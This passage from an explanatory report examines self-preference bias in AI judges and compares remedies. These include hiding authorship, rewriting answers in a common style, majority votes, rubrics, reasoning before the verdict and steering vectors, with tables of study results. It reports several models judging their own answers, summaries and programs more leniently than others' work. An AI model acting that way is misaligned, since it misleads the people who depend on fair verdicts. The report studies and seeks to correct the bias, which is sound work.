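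An audit also applies only to the model and settings it tested. An update can change a model's verdicts, as it did with Claude in the cryptocurrency disputes. Even the way a judge receives a label can affect its verdicts. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the checks periodically. A platform should at least repeat them whenever its model changes.

### Matching the remedy to the partiality

Each kind of partiality needs its own remedy, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

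| Partiality | Possible remedy | What it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the judge's own output | A judge from another family, or a panel | Tastes and errors that models share | Direct |
| For AI-written text | Rewriting both texts in one style | Differences in content | Direct, but only between models |
| By authorship label | Hiding the names | Style | Direct |
| For AI as a field | Putting real figures in the prompt | Questions with no reliable figures | Indirect |
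| For AI agents when sharing | Hiding which recipients are AIs | Habits copied from past play | Indirect |

Hiding names is the simplest remedy. It removes any bias caused by the hidden labels but does little about bias caused by style. The eight judges of medical answers favoured their own answers about as much without names as with them.

Rewriting competing answers in the same style can reduce a judge's bias toward its own. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in either an "attractive" or a "humorous" style. The study measures bias as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate outside models give them. In the attractive style, bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. In the humorous style, Qwen2.5 7B's bias fell from 8.4 to 5.9. Some bias remained in every case, perhaps because the judges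 also preferred the content of their own answers.

These contests were between models, and rewriting would be harder to apply to a dispute with a human writer. The rewriter is a model, so the judge would read the customer's complaint in a model's words. The rewriter might drop an important detail or strengthen one side's argument more than the other's. Rewriting is also the wrong remedy when style is part of what is being judged, as in a writing competition.

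The same study tried to reduce self-preference by making the models more alike. It trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations, after which their biases were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions the two companies had trained separately. This may help when one model's answer competes with another's, but it doesn't help a person competing with either. If many developers did this, panels of different models would also become less varied.

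### Instructions and votes in hiring

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies for models' preference for their own résumé summaries. In the first, they told the judge not to "consider or infer" whether a person or an AI had written the text, and to look only at the quality of the content. In the second, they took a majority vote among the original judge and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had little or no self-preference. The table shows the difference between the judge's chances of picking its own summary and of picking the human one, after controlling for quality.

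| Judge | No remedy | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 points | 30 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 points | 30 points | 23 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 points | 60 points | 29 points |

The instruction reduced the gap by between 17% and 62%, and the vote reduced it by between 60% and 71%. GPT-4o still had a gap of 61 points, so it chose its own summary in about four pairs out of five. Instructions to be neutral also did little in the identity experiments by Lehr and colleagues.

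The vote looks more effective, but much of its success may come from adding noise. Suppose the two small models toss coins, and the large judge picks the AI summary with probability p. The coins both favour the AI summary a quarter of the time, and they disagree half the time, leaving the large judge to decide. The panel therefore picks the AI summary with probability

1/4 + p/2

The original gap is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The panel's gap is p − 1/2, which is half as large. Two coin flips would therefore cut GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 41, even though they add no information about the résumés. If the small models agree more often than coins would, for instance because both tend to pick the first option, the large judge decides fewer cases and the gap shrinks further.

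Llama 3.2 3B did little better than chance in Yang and colleagues' test of easy cases, so this explanation is plausible. But random votes also halve a deserved advantage, so a better summary that GPT-4o would have chosen 91% of the time would win only about 70% of the time. The reported reductions measure only the bias, so they can't show whether the panel chose better candidates.

### Panels of strong judges

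A panel of capable models avoids that problem. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* took a majority vote among the largest judges from each of five model families on whether programs passed particular tests. As before, a ratio above 1 means more leniency towards a given model's failures than towards those of unrelated models.

| Model whose programs were judged | Ratio, judging alone | Ratio, panel of five |
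|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Favouritism by GPT-5 probably doesn't explain the panel's ratio of 4.18 for it, because GPT-5 has only one vote in five and at least two other judges must also have passed each faulty program. Either GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot or the judges have similar blind spots. Gemma's mistakes seem easy to spot, since the panel passed them less than half as often as other models' mistakes. Gemma itself passed them about as often as the others' mistakes, so its ratio of 1.03 looks neutral even though it was lenient towards itself compared with the panel.

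A panel vote can't remove errors that the judges share. The researchers looked at the requirements that every model's output had failed, where the only correct verdict is "fail". If the judges' mistakes were independent, their agreement on these items would be no better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.15 for code and 0.31 for following instructions, so several judges wrongly passed some of the same outputs. On the instruction test, the panel's reductions in self-preference were also too small to be statistically significant.

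Choosing accurate judges does not guarantee that they are fair. The study attributes the success of panels mainly to accurate judges, but its supporting analysis predicts the members' average ratio before any vote. More accurate members had higher ratios.

A panel can also amplify a preference its members share. If five judges each independently choose the AI-written product listing 80% of the time, a majority of them will choose it 94% of the time. The five models in the product experiment had a preference of roughly that strength, which the human readers did not share. No vote among those models would have revealed the difference, so an audit also needs human judges.

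### Narrower questions

A judge that has to give one overall verdict has plenty of room for taste. Asking narrower questions should leave less.

Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the answer that won on most of them. In four models that strongly favoured their own answers, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still recognise clearly better answers. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from about 31 points to 9. The published figures imply that the other three improved by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the 31.5%. One judge's five verdicts are also not independent, because a judge that favours an answer's style may rate it higher on both clarity and logic.

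Rubrics divide the task further into yes-or-no questions, each about a single requirement. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found significantly less self-preference with rubrics than with direct comparisons of two answers, but no less than with simple scoring. Self-preference persisted even when a computer could check every requirement. GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on 97% of the programming tests, but its self-preference ratio was still 20.

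A judge can have a high ratio and still catch most of its own failures. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20. To check whether GPT-5's mistakes were just harder to spot, the researchers compared programs that were about equally hard for all 12 judges. The ratio dropped to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and to zero in the easiest, so difficulty explains only part of the result.

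Judges show more self-preference on some requirements than on others. In a set of medical conversations, self-preference was stronger for questions about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. It was also stronger for negatively worded items, which ask whether an answer has a particular fault. GPT-5 scored its own medical answers 4.6 points higher out of 100 than the reference panel did, after adjustment for its general strictness. Removing the items on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference on the instruction test. Looking for such disagreement may be a useful way to find badly written criteria, but it would miss any bias that all the judges share.

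### Reasoning before the verdict

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning at length before deciding makes a judge fairer. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to vote for their own wrong answers in mathematics, factual questions and code. But when Roytburg and colleagues compared those votes with votes for other models' wrong answers, they found only limited evidence that reasoning reduced self-preference. In Yang and colleagues' test, asking judges to explain themselves first sometimes raised the bias slightly.

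*Beyond the Surface* compared three judges built on the same underlying model. The ordinary version had a bias of 2.6 points, one reasoning version had 4.8, and the other reasoning version, QwQ-32B, had 0.6. QwQ-32B's bias had little room to be large, because outside judges already preferred its answers 92% of the time.

The rubric study varied the amount of reasoning directly. On the instruction test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at each of three fixed levels of reasoning effort, while its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 throughout. All these ratios have wide uncertainty, but they provide no evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference.

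These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 20% of faulty answers, whoever wrote them, and reasoning lowers that rate to 12% for its own answers and 8% for other models'. It then accepts two fifths fewer of its own faulty answers, which is the kind of improvement that Chen and colleagues measured. But the ratio of the first rate to the second has risen from 1 to 1.5, so the judge has become more partial as well as more accurate.

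This could happen if a model that reworks a problem tends to repeat its original error. On open-ended questions there may be no error for reasoning to uncover, and the judge might only produce arguments for the answer it already liked. Reasoning is therefore worth using where answers can be checked, but a platform shouldn't rely on it to make a contest fair.

### Changing the judge from inside

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove self-preference by altering a judge model's internal activity. As a model reads, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a fixed list, called a steering vector, that would push the judge away from its own answers when added to these numbers. One method averaged the difference in these numbers between fair and unfair verdicts. The other adjusted the vector step by step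 until it made the desired verdict more likely.

In one study, Llama 3.1 8B judged its own news summaries against GPT-3.5's. A vote for its own summary counted as deserved if at least two of three outside models agreed. The researchers tested several fixes, including a written reminder about self-preference, which corrected none of the undeserved votes, and further training on examples of good and bad verdicts.

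The first two columns of figures below are their results with authorship hidden during steering. As an illustration, the last two apply those rates to 100 votes that a judge has cast for itself and show how many would be wrong after the remedy.

| Remedy | Undeserved votes reversed | Deserved votes reversed | Wrong votes if 60 were deserved | Wrong votes if 90 were deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
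| None | – | – | 40 | 10 |
| Further training | 49% | 11% | 27 | 15 |
| Steering, adjusted vector | 97% | 47% | 29 | 43 |
| Steering, averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 53 | 79 |

The study's headline figure of 97% is misleading on its own. The averaged vector reversed nearly all of the judge's votes for itself, deserved or not, so it mostly replaced a bias towards the judge's own work with a bias against it. The adjusted vector was somewhat better at distinguishing deserved votes from undeserved ones. These results come from one small model on one task, and Barzdukas and colleagues describe the vectors as unstable on deserved votes.

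### Correcting too far

Over-correction is a particular danger with good judges, as the last column of the table shows. If 90 of a judge's 100 votes for itself are deserved, a correction can fix at most ten errors but could overturn 90 correct votes, so even the mildest remedy does more harm than good. Strong models may well be in this position on checkable tasks such as mathematics, where most of their votes for themselves are correct.

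A standard correction could also make a judge less fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already favoured other models' answers over its own, so deducting marks from its own work, on the assumption that all models favour themselves, would increase that bias. Yang and colleagues tested their remedy only on models that favoured themselves, so its effect on a judge like Claude is unknown.

The same risk applies to AI-written work in general. An employer could close the gap in success rates between AI-written and human-written applications by penalising anything that reads like a model's prose. That would punish applicants whose summaries were clearer because a model helped, and probably some people who write that way themselves. Equal success rates are the right target only if the two groups' work is equally good. Matching human readers' choices is a better target, but people may mark AI prose down for reasons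 unrelated to its quality.

A safer test of any remedy is to count wrong verdicts both for and against the AI-written side. The platform in the example already has disputes with agreed outcomes. It could use the remedy to rerun those the AI-written side deserved to win and those it deserved to lose, and keep the remedy only if the errors it corrects in the second group outweigh the new errors it causes in the first.
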